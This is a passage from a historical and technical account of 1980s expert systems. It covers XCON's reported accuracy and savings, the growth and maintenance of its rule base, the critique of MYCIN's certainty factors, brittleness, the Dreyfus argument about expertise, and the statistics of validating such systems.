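By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON configured over 97 per cent of the orders that Digital received for VAX-11 systems. This figure measures how many orders the program handled, not how many it configured correctly. If XCON handled 97 per cent of orders but made a mistake in one of every ten, it would have configured only about 87 per cent of all orders correctly.

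Later accounts tend to give a similar number as a measure of accuracy. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, lecture notes from Middlesex University, states that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and achieved 95–98 per cent accuracy. Digital may have measured accuracy separately and arrived at that range. Since the two figures are so close, somebody may instead have mistaken the share of orders processed for the share processed correctly.

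XCON became more reliable after 1980. McDermott wrote in 1981 of its "newfound reliability", and Bobrow and colleagues reported that it had made configurations more accurate as well as quicker. Neither gave a later figure comparable with the 40 per cent of orders that had problem reports in 1980. Comparing XCON with people is also complicated, because XCON specified details that the editors had left to the technicians and so had more opportunities to be wrong.

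### What XCON saved

Faster and more accurate configuration was worth a good deal to Digital. Bobrow and colleagues also reported an unexpected benefit. XCON configured most orders in a more consistent style than the editors had, so the company could tune the factory for those orders. The editors also produced more and were reportedly happier now that they could concentrate on the interesting problems.

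None of the first-hand accounts from the early and middle 1980s gives a dollar figure for XCON's savings. McDermott's 1981 history has none, and neither does *R1 And Beyond*, a 1983 talk on the company's experience by Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, later printed in *AI Magazine*. Bobrow and colleagues wrote only of "significant monetary advantage". The well-known amounts appear in later retellings, which disagree. The Middlesex notes give $25 million a year, while a web article, *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, gives $40 million for 1986.

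Both amounts are estimates, and presumably both came from Digital, since nobody else knew what its orders and delays cost. Digital was well placed to estimate them but had an interest in the result. Polit wrote that XCON had given the company the image of a leading practitioner of AI, at a time when it was open to entering the market for AI software. The two figures may also cover different things, since savings can be stated before or after maintenance costs are subtracted. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of the company's team, dealt with a group of configuration systems that included XCON. An estimate for the whole group would be larger than one for XCON alone.

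The web article also quotes McDermott as saying that R1 saved Digital more each year than it had cost to build and maintain over its entire lifetime. That could be true without annual savings of tens of millions of dollars. Bobrow and colleagues put the work of turning the prototype into XCON at over 50 person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, 50 person-years would cost $5 million, so savings of $6 million a year would have exceeded the cost of that work.

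### From 750 rules to 6,200

Published counts of XCON's rules vary widely, mostly because the program kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the highest figure in the table below, after seven years of growth. All the other figures are approximate.

| Date | Rules | State of the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for Digital's test; delivered in 1980 | McDermott |
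| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite at Carnegie Mellon | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | With corrections and new functions | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's staff take over maintenance | Polit |
| 1983–84 | 2,500 | "Today" in Polit's talk and its printed version | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also configures PDP-11 computers | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor | Soloway and colleagues |

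Some of the differences come from what people counted. McDermott's conference paper gives 772 rules for June 1980, but only 480 of them concerned configuration. The rest held more general knowledge the program needed to use those 480. The paper also describes the version from before the rewrite, so its count differs from the 500 in his later history. Butler Cox's higher figure of 8,000 may include related programs.

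XCON probably grew more gradually than the apparent jump from 3,500 to 6,200 rules within a year suggests. Bobrow and colleagues described what 2,500 added rules did, but adding 2,500 to the original 700 or 750 gives less than 3,500, so at least some of their numbers were probably out of date when they published. Their breakdown still shows that nearly half of the added rules improved XCON at work it was already supposed to do. Somewhat less than 40 per cent made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10 per cent made minor ones. About 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 per cent extended the task, for instance to laying out equipment on the floor.

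### Handing the program over

In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 people to take over R1 from the university. McDermott reported cheerfully that those who would change the rules needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the rule language of the new version, and could then make suitable corrections. He expected Digital's staff to do all further work on the program from January 1981.

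Polit remembered it as successful but difficult. Most of the group were engineers without expertise in AI, none of them knew the rule language, and they needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage by themselves. McDermott and Polit may have had different standards, because learning to write a correct rule takes less time than learning what it will do among a thousand others. Digital had the same trouble with XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff draw up orders, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. The company then started a training programme, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems.

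### When maintenance became a question of reliability

Computer makers change their products constantly, and every new disk drive or cabinet can make a correct rule wrong. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of XCON's rules changed every year, which for 6,200 rules is roughly 60 a week. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system nobody updated would soon be obsolete. XCON's reliability depended largely on how easily it could be changed, because a late or mistaken change meant bad configurations for the company's newest products.

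McDermott had been optimistic about this in 1981, reporting that R1 had taken on large, unplanned new functions with virtually no change to its existing rules. But he also concluded from his group's 1980 rewrite of the program that adding knowledge bit by bit makes a knowledge base convoluted and harder to read, and he expected R1 to need rewriting more than once. A third of the rules disappeared in that rewrite, even though the new version could do more. The builders eliminated about 150 of them by removing repetition, finding more general rules or simplifying the program's methods.

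The engine chooses special cases over general ones, which helps to explain how rules could be easy to add but hard to maintain. Suppose a maintainer copies the disk-drive rule, adds the condition that a tape drive is also waiting for a place, and changes the copy to put the disk drive on a different massbus. Because the new rule matches more of the data, the engine will choose it whenever a tape drive is waiting. The original rule is unchanged, so someone who reads it will still think it decides where the disk drive goes. A maintainer might remember the exception among 750 rules, but with 6,200 rules, half of them changing each year, the person who wrote it may have moved to another job.

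The original Lisp version of OPS5 was too slow for production, so Digital rewrote it in Bliss, a faster language. Lisp still had better tools for finding faults, and Bobrow and colleagues reported that the maintainers made each change in the Lisp version first, then transferred it to the version that processed real orders.

In 1987 Soloway and colleagues still considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but wrote that the system was becoming harder to change. Digital had therefore developed RIME, a new rule-based language intended to make maintenance easier, and was writing XCON's successor in it. Also to make maintenance easier, researchers at Carnegie Mellon were working on higher-level shells that would actively help people add and test knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues described this work in 1986, when developers were already using the shells to rebuild prototypes of the configurer.

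Soloway and colleagues evaluated how much easier the successor might be to maintain than XCON. Digital was still writing it, so they were judging its potential. Finding out whether RIME kept a large rule base manageable would take several years of new products and of new maintainers changing rules that others had written.

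## Errors in the rules and at the limits of their subject

An expert system can give a wrong diagnosis or recommendation while running as designed, and the error can stay hidden for much longer than a wrong computer layout. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, explained that an expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge. The model can be false even if programmers have removed every bug from the software.

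### Where the errors came from

The pump adviser from the first section can show how this happens. (The new rules are invented too.) Suppose the senior fitter supplies this one:

- IF the bearing housing is below 80 °C, THEN the bearing is not overheating.

The specialist learned his temperature figure on pumps that the factory has since replaced, and it is wrong for the new ones, whose bearings begin to fail at 70 °C. The knowledge engineer records his figure accurately, the engine applies the rule correctly, and a technician who types HOW sees a rule that looks sensible. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, warned that an expert with limited knowledge could cause a system to give vague or incorrect answers, and suggested using several experts, either one for each part of the subject or several for the same part.

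According to Bobrow and colleagues, the builders of Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor learned late that the expert behind its first knowledge base had a very different style from a number of other experts. His style may have been just as good, but a company that asks only one specialist cannot tell which of his rules the rest of the profession would accept.

Asking more people can reveal disagreements without settling them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, reprints their electronic messages from 1976. In one, a colleague passed on a warning from Ken Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, that even if Stanford's specialists agreed on the certainty factors, specialists on the East Coast probably would not.

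The fitter may also be right and the record wrong. Rule 4 concludes that the inlet filter is blocked if the inlet pressure and the water flow are both low. Perhaps what he actually said was:

- IF the inlet pressure is low AND the water flow is low AND the inlet valve is open, THEN the inlet filter is blocked.

If an expert mentions a valve in passing because it seems obvious, the knowledge engineer may leave it out of the rules. A technician using the system may then spend the morning cleaning a filter when the real trouble is a closed valve. Lydiard described a simple precaution, which was to give the expert a written version of each interview to correct.

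Pride was a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper-moving parts of copiers. According to Bobrow and colleagues, its builders wrote more than 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before they wrote any code. The experts corrected the document. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following it strictly, which exposed some of what the experts did but had not mentioned.

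A missing rule can produce a wrong answer as well as no answer. Suppose that nobody has thought of this one:

- IF the pump is vibrating AND the mounting bolts are loose, THEN the mounting is at fault.

A pump with loose bolts, low oil and a hot housing still satisfies Rules 1 and 2, so the adviser reports a worn bearing at 0.6. The technician cannot see from the screen that the builders never considered the mounting.

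Rules from different people can also conflict:

- IF the bearing housing is hot, THEN stop the pump.
- IF the bearing housing is hot, THEN keep the pump running and call a fitter.

Two rules might conflict, for example, when the maintenance department supplied one and the production department the other. The recommendation may then depend on which rule comes first in the file, although neither department intended the order to matter.

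The user and the writer of a rule may mean different things by the same word. Suppose a fitter writes a rule for a pump in which "low oil" means that the oil is below the lower mark when the pump is stopped. A technician checks the level while the pump is running and some of the oil is in circulation, and answers yes when the system asks whether the oil is low. The system then makes a wrong diagnosis from a correct rule. The same problem arose in MYCIN, which asked whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". Its builders let rule writers add a clarification, which appeared if the user typed a question mark, but acknowledged that they could not guarantee to eliminate ambiguity.

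### Programs that checked the rules

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) wrote an early program to find some of these errors automatically. They developed it for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer chemotherapy. The program grouped the rules that set the same item, such as a dose, and listed all the combinations of their conditions in a table. It looked for combinations where rules gave different values (a conflict), more than one rule gave the same value (redundancy), or no rule applied (a possible gap).

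The pump adviser's table for bearing lubrication would have four rows, because the oil can be low or normal and the housing can be hot or normal. Rule 1 covers only the row with low oil and a hot housing. The checker would list the other three as possible gaps, and someone would have to decide whether any of them needed a rule. A hot housing with normal oil might need one. The work grows quickly with the number of conditions, since ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations.

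By the early 1990s, checkers could also find rules that led back to their own conditions, conclusions that nothing could reach, and rules that repeated another rule with extra conditions. O'Keefe and O'Leary called these patterns "anomalies" because some were deliberate. Some shells, for example, allowed conflicting rules so that a system could offer more than one conclusion.

Another approach was to check new rules against knowledge of the subject, as a program named TEIRESIAS did for additions to MYCIN. O'Keefe and O'Leary gave the example of a living room. A description without a couch is probably incomplete, and one with a bathtub is probably wrong. But someone has to supply this background knowledge and keep it up to date, and it can contain mistakes too.

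A checker can easily catch the conflict between the two rules about a hot housing, because their conditions are the same and their conclusions are incompatible. It would probably miss this one:

- IF the bearing is worn, THEN stop the pump.
- IF the pump feeds the boiler, THEN keep the pump running.

Lydiard reported that the checkers could recognise a contradiction only between pairs of rules with similar conditions and directly opposite conclusions. Lydiard thought that contradictions that emerged through a chain of deductions were almost certainly more common and more troublesome. For example, two rules may have conditions with nothing in common and conflict only when the inference engine works out that a pump feeding the boiler has a worn bearing.

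Rule 4 would also pass, even without the condition about the valve. It does not conflict with any other rule, and comparing the rules with one another cannot reveal what the fitter said in the interview.

Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center in Austin, Texas, began work on the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA) in 1986. EVA was meant to combine checks for correctness, consistency and completeness with tools for testing. In *Testing Expert Systems*, Chang and Stachowitz described how EVA could generate test cases. One method followed paths through the rules until every rule had run at least once. For an eight-rule program that graded a quiz, four invented students were enough.

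A second method tested rules using limits that the builders had stated separately. In Chang and Stachowitz's example, one container can hold 5 gallons of water and another can hold 2. The test pours 2 gallons from the large container into the small one twice, without emptying the small one in between. A faulty rule adds the amounts, leaving 4 gallons in the small container. The corrected rule also checks that there is enough water to pour and that the small container will not overflow.

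This test exposes a missing condition only because somebody had written down the size of the small container. A test that merely runs Rule 4 will report that the filter is blocked, as the rule specifies. To find the mistake, somebody has to know about the valve. Chang and Stachowitz had only started to implement the generator, and they expected that independent experts might have to judge the answers when the correct output was unknown or hard to define.

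Redundancy matters more when rules have certainty factors. If two people both enter Rule 3, the engine counts the metal particles as evidence twice, and the support for a worn bearing rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A checker can find duplicate rules, but it can't tell from the rules that two different findings carry the same information.

### The criticism of certainty factors

Suppose that the control room has a temperature display and an alarm light, and that the same sensor on the bearing housing drives both. The pump adviser has two rules:

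- IF the temperature display is high, THEN the bearing is overheating (strength 0.6).
- IF the temperature alarm is lit, THEN the bearing is overheating (strength 0.6).

The combining formula gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. But the light comes on whenever the display passes a set temperature, so someone who has seen the display learns nothing from the light. If the sensor is faulty, the display and the light are both wrong. A third rule of the same strength, based on a printed log from the same sensor, would raise the total to 0.936.

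Barclay Adams had identified the assumption behind this. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a substantial part of MYCIN's model was equivalent to probability theory with the assumption that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, went on to work out what the numbers could mean in terms of probability. His starting point was the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

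λ = P(finding | hypothesis true) ÷ P(finding | hypothesis false)

A certainty factor can then be read as

CF = (λ − 1) ÷ λ if λ is 1 or more, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is less than 1.

On this reading, a certainty factor of 0.6 means that the finding is 2.5 times as probable if the bearing is overheating as if it is not. In probability theory, the ratios of independent findings are multiplied, so two such findings give a ratio of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. This converts back to a certainty factor of (6.25 − 1) ÷ 6.25 = 0.84, the same result as MYCIN's formula. That would be right for two independent sensors. But once the technician knows what the display shows, the light has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 2.5 and the certainty factor should stay at 0.6.

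The figure of 0.84 measures a change in belief, not an 84 per cent chance, so the resulting probability depends on how common overheating was to begin with. A ratio of 6.25 raises the probability to only about 6 per cent if one pump in a hundred overheats, but to about 86 per cent if half of them do.

Heckerman proved that the certainty-factor model needs the findings to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. It also needs the network of rules to form a tree. He emphasised that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. His later article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explained that the independence condition is hard to meet when there are more than two possibilities. An aircraft's speed and size might be independent among aircraft of any one type, but "not a bomber" covers both fighters and airliners, and in that mixture a small aircraft is more likely to be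 fast.

A different problem arises when one effect has several possible causes. In Heckerman's example, two neighbours telephone Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding, which gives a certainty factor of 0.94 for a burglary. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. This should make a burglary seem less likely, but the rules make it seem more likely, because they treat the earthquake as evidence for the alarm and the alarm as evidence for a burglary.

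Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not solve this. If nobody had telephoned, news of an earthquake should not change Holmes's belief in a burglary, but the new rule would still lower it. To get every case right, the builder needs a separate rule for each combination of calls and news, and can no longer add rules one at a time as independent pieces. The pump adviser's fifth rule causes the same fault, because under Rule 2 vibration inferred from a blocked filter counts as support for a worn bearing.

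Heckerman also thought that the rules required specialists to make awkward estimates. Doctors prefer to judge how often a disease causes a symptom, but a diagnostic rule requires an estimate of how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. The strength of that evidence depends on how common the disease is and what else could cause the symptom. A fitter, for instance, may know how often worn bearings shed metal without knowing how much metal comes from other parts of the pump.

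### How much the exact numbers mattered

MYCIN's builders knew about many of these problems. In January 1976 Shortliffe outlined five alternative models in an internal memo. The team never adopted the one he favoured, partly for lack of time but largely because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. The builders also admitted that one certainty factor could express several things at once. A low number might mean the evidence was weak or the author doubted the rule. A high number might partly reflect how dangerous an organism was, as with *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive bacterium that the builders wanted doctors to consider even when it was not especially likely.

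They argued in defence that the exact certainty factors often made little difference. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this by rounding all the certainty factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. With five intervals, for instance, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and with two they were 0.5 and 1.

| Intervals from 0 to 1 | Cases with a different treatment | Cases with the same organisms |
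|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

Even on the crudest scale, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in seven of the ten cases. The three cases with a different treatment were among those in which it listed different organisms. The builders gave several reasons why the treatment usually stayed the same: chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug could treat many different organisms.

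Ten cases are few, but the result is good evidence that MYCIN did not need precise numbers. It is much weaker evidence about Heckerman's objection, because rounding the values does not change the combining formula or its assumption of independence. The builders' last reason applies to medicine but not to a factory system that has to name the one part to replace, and Adams had warned that the model might be unreliable for choosing a single best diagnosis.

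Small certainty factors were another worry, because MYCIN treats a conclusion as unknown unless its total is above 0.2. Two findings worth 0.1 each combine to 0.19, so the conclusion stays unknown. If one of them is worth 0.15, the total is 0.235 and the conclusion can trigger further rules. Clancey objected to such small values for this reason in 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, disputed the claim that the system was insensitive to the values of its certainty factors.

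Heckerman reported that certainty factors had become the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Builders applied them to other subjects, which did not necessarily have MYCIN's short chains of reasoning or an equivalent of its broad-spectrum drugs. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman, a critic of MYCIN's method, and Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, recommended replacing certainty factors with belief networks. A belief network records which things directly affect which others and uses probability theory to calculate the rest. If a burglar alarm sounds, for example, news of an earthquake can make a burglary less likely. Efficient methods for these calculations appeared only during the 1980s, and exact calculation could still become impractical in networks with many interconnections.

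### Brittleness

Expert systems could do well on ordinary cases and then fail badly, often without warning, on one that differed in some way the rules did not mention. This failing was called "brittleness", and better arithmetic would not have fixed it, because the builders had never considered such cases.

Much of the trouble came from the kind of knowledge in the rules. MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but, as Bobrow and colleagues pointed out, it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. They called such systems "shallow". A "deep" system, such as the research program Sophie, represents the principles behind its subject. Sophie could work out how a device should behave from how its parts worked. If the device behaved differently, Sophie used the same knowledge to suggest which parts might be broken.

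Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, described a hypothetical patient whose illness shallow rules would miss. The patient has two diseases, one that raises the concentration of a substance in the blood and one that lowers it, and so may have a normal reading. No sensible specialist would write a rule linking either disease to a normal reading, so a program with only shallow rules finds nothing wrong. With a causal model, it could add the two effects and infer that they might cancel out.

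Such combinations are common in medicine because doctors often treat a disease by compensating for its effects. Similarly, if a factory pump with a worn impeller delivers too little water, an operator may run it faster until the flow is normal. A rule that looks for low flow will then not detect the wear.

Kingston had already noted that causal models needed a lot of computing and were of little use where nobody knew the causes. Szolovits and Pauker added that even models of well-understood processes needed more detail than doctors could supply.

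A program could in principle use simple associations for simple cases and a causal model for difficult ones. ABEL, a medical program for disorders of the body's acid and salt balance, had five levels of detail. It started at the least detailed level and went deeper when new data did not fit its explanation. But almost any unexpected finding tended to send it straight to the most detailed level, when it might only have needed to drop the explanation.

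The underlying problem, as Szolovits and Pauker put it, is how a program can recognise that an apparently simple case is not simple without treating every case as complex. A rule-based system checks only the conditions in its rules. If someone uses the pump adviser on an air compressor and reports low oil, a hot housing and vibration, it will diagnose a worn bearing with a certainty factor of 0.6, as it would for a pump, because none of its rules tests for the type of machine. The certainty factor does not show that the case is unusual, because it measures only how strongly the findings mentioned in the rules support the diagnosis.

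Builders could add a question about the type of machine. Bobrow and colleagues wanted knowledge engineers to define the conditions under which a system's knowledge stops applying, and observed that the rules in most practical systems often left these limits out. But writing down the limits helps only with those that somebody has foreseen. For example, a system that checks whether the machine is a pump will still accept a pump that moves acid, even if its rules were written for pumps that move water.

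### Whether experts follow rules at all

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, thought the trouble began with the idea of expertise itself. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor has specified, while an expert changes gear when the situation calls for it, without working anything out, and may not be able to say at what speed. According to the Dreyfuses, experts see what to do because a situation resembles others they have met.

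If experts no longer use rules, a knowledge engineer who asks an expert for them will get the rules that beginners learn. A system built from those rules may become competent, but it would not perform at an expert's level even if more rules were added.

The brothers supported this with an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers read to him about once a second, and he more than held his own. This is good evidence that he needed little conscious analysis to play well. It does not show that he was not following rules, because people can also follow a well-practised procedure without thinking about it.

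Feigenbaum had already given an answer of this kind in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with Pamela McCorduck. Children learning to tie their shoes think about every step, while adults do it without thinking because they have "compiled" the knowledge, as a computer translates a program into a faster form. On this view, the rules are still there and a patient interviewer can recover them. The Dreyfuses replied that this was like saying that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels are still using invisible ones.

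Bobrow and colleagues advised knowledge engineers to watch experts solve real problems instead of only asking how they did it. They thought experts usually work from specialised knowledge built up through practice, and return to fundamentals mainly in difficult and unusual cases. Watching experts reduces the risk of collecting textbook rules, but the engineer still has to guess what the expert noticed and what the expert would have done if the case had been different.

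The philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed MYCIN's builders to say whether they were modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think, and they answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions, comparable to those of experts, and that doctors could understand. If a program can do that, it hardly matters to a company whether experts follow rules. But the Dreyfuses also predicted that such programs would fall short of the best human experts, and trials could test that.

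XCON looked like a counterexample to the Dreyfuses' prediction that expert systems would not match human experts. They replied that configuring computers involved so many combinations that even Digital's experienced editors had to work through it step by step, so a program could match them. Their explanation is plausible, since McDermott found that the job depended on a great deal of detailed knowledge about parts. But it also makes the prediction harder to test, unless someone can say before building a system whether the experts in that job work by intuition.

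Bobrow and colleagues, who built expert systems themselves, recommended them for fairly routine tasks and warned against using them for problems that depended mainly on common sense or required an understanding of human intentions. A routine job can still contain such problems. American Express's Authorizer's Assistant, for example, could not allow for family emergencies.

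## Testing whether a system was good enough to use

Even for a routine job, a company had to decide whether the program was good enough. With ordinary software, the buyer can write down what the program must do, run it and check the results against those requirements. O'Keefe and O'Leary gave the example of a compiler, which translates a programming language into machine code. The language's standard defines what every legal program means, so a compiler that mistranslates even one is invalid. Tax advice is much harder to assess, because judging how far it falls short of a good plan takes considerable expertise.

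Engineers distinguished between verification and validation. Verification covers mistakes in construction, including the rule conflicts that automatic checkers looked for. Validation means judging whether the answers are good enough for their intended use, and a program can pass every check of its rules but still fail validation.

### Why acceptance tests fitted badly

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, found in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), a report for NASA, that most AI programs had no proper specification. Builders often discovered what a system could do while they were building it, so they could not say in advance what counted as success. Without a specification, users might not recognise a failure, because almost any answer can look reasonable until somebody checks it, for example by performing an autopsy or taking the engine apart.

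Testers usually compared the program with people instead. They could mark its answers against the objectively correct ones, or against those experts gave from the same information. Finding the correct answer might mean operating on a patient or dismantling a machine that still worked. The correct answer could also be an unfair standard if no specialist could have reached it from the available evidence.

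Experts' answers were easier to obtain, but experts disagreed. Rushby pointed out that if specialists agree with one another only 70 per cent of the time, it makes no sense to demand that a program agree with one of them 90 per cent of the time. Somebody also had to choose the experts, and often did so by seniority, salary or reputation. Rushby wanted the builders and their customers to agree on the standard before construction began, when nobody yet knew which standard would make the program look good.

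In a few subjects, testers could avoid this problem. It is hard to work out quickly which fault in an electrical circuit has caused a set of symptoms, but fairly easy to calculate the symptoms of a known fault. A tester can therefore put a fault into a mathematical model of the circuit, give the resulting symptoms to the expert system and see whether it finds the fault. A computer can repeat this thousands of times without using an expert's time. The method needs an accurate model of the subject, which medicine and credit control did not have.

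Expert systems were also changing while people tested them. Builders started from a prototype and kept extending it, and O'Keefe and O'Leary noted that this made it hard to know when to validate. Digital, for example, tested R1 on 50 orders and made repairs after every ten. Rushby recounted that the original plan was for 12 experts to examine 50 new orders every three weeks until the results were good enough.

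Many of the test orders were trivial, and nobody looked for difficult ones. The experts also disagreed about how to configure a computer. Rushby also complained that Digital had confused testing for development, which finds faults to repair, with testing for acceptance. A year later, nobody knew whether the technicians were following the program's detailed layouts.

### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

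MYCIN's builders dealt with disagreement among experts more carefully. In 1979 Victor Yu and his colleagues published an evaluation of the system's advice on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain that can kill within days. They chose ten difficult cases from hospital records to cover several kinds of meningitis.

MYCIN prescribed treatment for each case, and so did eight people working from the same written summary: five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a doctor training in the specialty, a more junior doctor and a medical student. The treatment the patients had actually received counted as a ninth human prescription. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for every case without knowing who or what had written them. Rushby explained that this blinding was important because experts who know they are judging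 a computer may base their marks on their opinion of computers instead of on the advice.

The judges could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own choice, as an acceptable alternative or as unacceptable. With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber received 80 ratings. MYCIN's prescriptions were acceptable in 52 of these, or 65 per cent. The five specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent, and the student scored 30 per cent.

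MYCIN's score of 65 per cent is a share of the judges' ratings, so it does not mean that 35 per cent of patients would have received the wrong drugs. The judges often disagreed about what was acceptable, which lowered everyone's score. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, too little to show that the program was better. The evaluation is good evidence that MYCIN's prescriptions for difficult cases were, on average, about as acceptable as those of Stanford's specialists, and much more acceptable than the student's.

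The MYCIN evaluation tested the program's decisions on information that somebody had already collected and written up, so it could not show what would happen if a busy doctor misunderstood one of the program's questions. The builders had deliberately set out to establish that the decisions were sound before they studied whether doctors found the program useful.

The evaluation also counted how often MYCIN made the dangerous error of failing to cover a treatable organism. This happened in none of the ten cases, which is reassuring, but ten cases are too few to show much about an error that happens once in a hundred patients.

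### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a program makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it makes none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest error rate that a clean test still allows at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent. For ten cases:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 26 per cent. A program that endangered one patient in four would still pass a ten-case test about once in 18 attempts, since 0.75^10 is about 0.056.

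The same equation gives the number of cases needed to show that the rate is below some chosen limit:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Cases, all without an error | Highest error rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

For all but the smallest tests, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if the system makes no errors, and about 4,740 if it makes one.

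The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that testers draw them at random from those the program will handle in use. It also assumes that somebody recognises every error and that the program does not change during the test. These conditions are hard to meet. Yu and his colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases, so the 26 per cent limit applies to cases of that kind and not to meningitis patients in general. XCON would have changed during the test, because 3,000 orders at ten a week would take nearly six years and about half of its rules changed every year.

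Expert judges were also slow and expensive. Rushby reported that in an early evaluation of MYCIN, experts who had agreed to take part took a year to return all the booklets. With eight judges per case, 3,000 cases would need 24,000 ratings for the program alone.

Statistical comparisons of average performance did not solve this problem, and could even reward small tests. Rushby described a method that Robert O'Keefe had proposed, in which the tester takes the difference between the program's score and the expert's on each case, then calculates a confidence interval for the average difference:

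average difference ± t × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a number from a standard table. If the interval includes zero, the tester may consider the program's performance acceptable. Suppose that a program scores 5 points worse than the expert on average, with a standard deviation of 10. With ten cases, the interval runs from about −12.2 to 2.2, so the program passes. With 40 cases and the same average and standard deviation, it runs from about −8.2 to −1.8, and the program fails. A company can therefore make a program that is worse than the expert more likely to pass by testing it on fewer cases.

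An average score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A program that gives slightly better advice than the expert on 99 patients and fatal advice on the hundredth may still have an excellent average.

### "How badly can it fail?"

In *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), a paper for a workshop in Saint Paul, Minnesota, Rushby argued that for many systems the important question about deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. He was thinking mainly of safety-critical systems, but thought the point applied wherever some failures would do harm out of proportion to the benefits of normal use. Software engineers were still arguing about whether the methods that make a program work well are also the best for showing that it cannot fail badly.

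In the NASA report, Rushby turned this question into a way of writing requirements. He first separated the "service" requirements, such as the form of the input, the speed and the explanation facility, which builders could specify and test as they would for any program. He then divided the remaining requirements, which concerned the system's competence, into two kinds. Desired competence is how well the system should perform, usually compared with experts, and may be impossible to define exactly. Minimum competence is the worst performance allowed, and Rushby hoped builders could sometimes define this exactly.

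His example was AALPS, a program developed at SRI to plan how the army should load tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best loading plan, or tell whether a given plan was the best. But a second program can check whether AALPS's plans keep the aircraft balanced, even if it can't make good plans itself. Crews sometimes drop equipment by parachute, and the aircraft must stay balanced while heavy loads move about inside it and leave through the door. The second program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage of unloading and reject any plan that would make the aircraft unstable.

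The same division can be applied to a program that prescribes antibiotics. (This adviser is invented.) Its desired competence might be to choose a treatment that most specialists would accept. Its minimum competence might include these requirements:

- It never recommends a drug if the patient's record lists an allergy to it.
- It never recommends a dose above the limit for the patient's weight and kidney function.
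- It never recommends a dose if the weight or the kidney test is missing.
- It never leaves out treatment for a likely organism that could kill the patient before the laboratory results arrive.

Suppose specialists accept 65 per cent of one version's prescriptions and 55 per cent of another's, but the first version recommends a fatal dose for one in 200 patients. A comparison of average scores favours the first version. A ten-case test would probably not include a fatal dose, because the chance of seeing none in ten cases is 0.995^10, or about 95 per cent.

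A separate program could compare every recommended dose with the limit, both during testing and in use. The hospital would not have to estimate from a sample how often the adviser exceeds the limit, because the checker would stop each excessive dose before a doctor saw it. The ELEKTRA railway signalling system also used a separate checker, though there the rules did the checking. The protection depends on the limit and the patient's record being correct. If somebody has entered a child's weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms, the checker will allow more than twice the safe dose.

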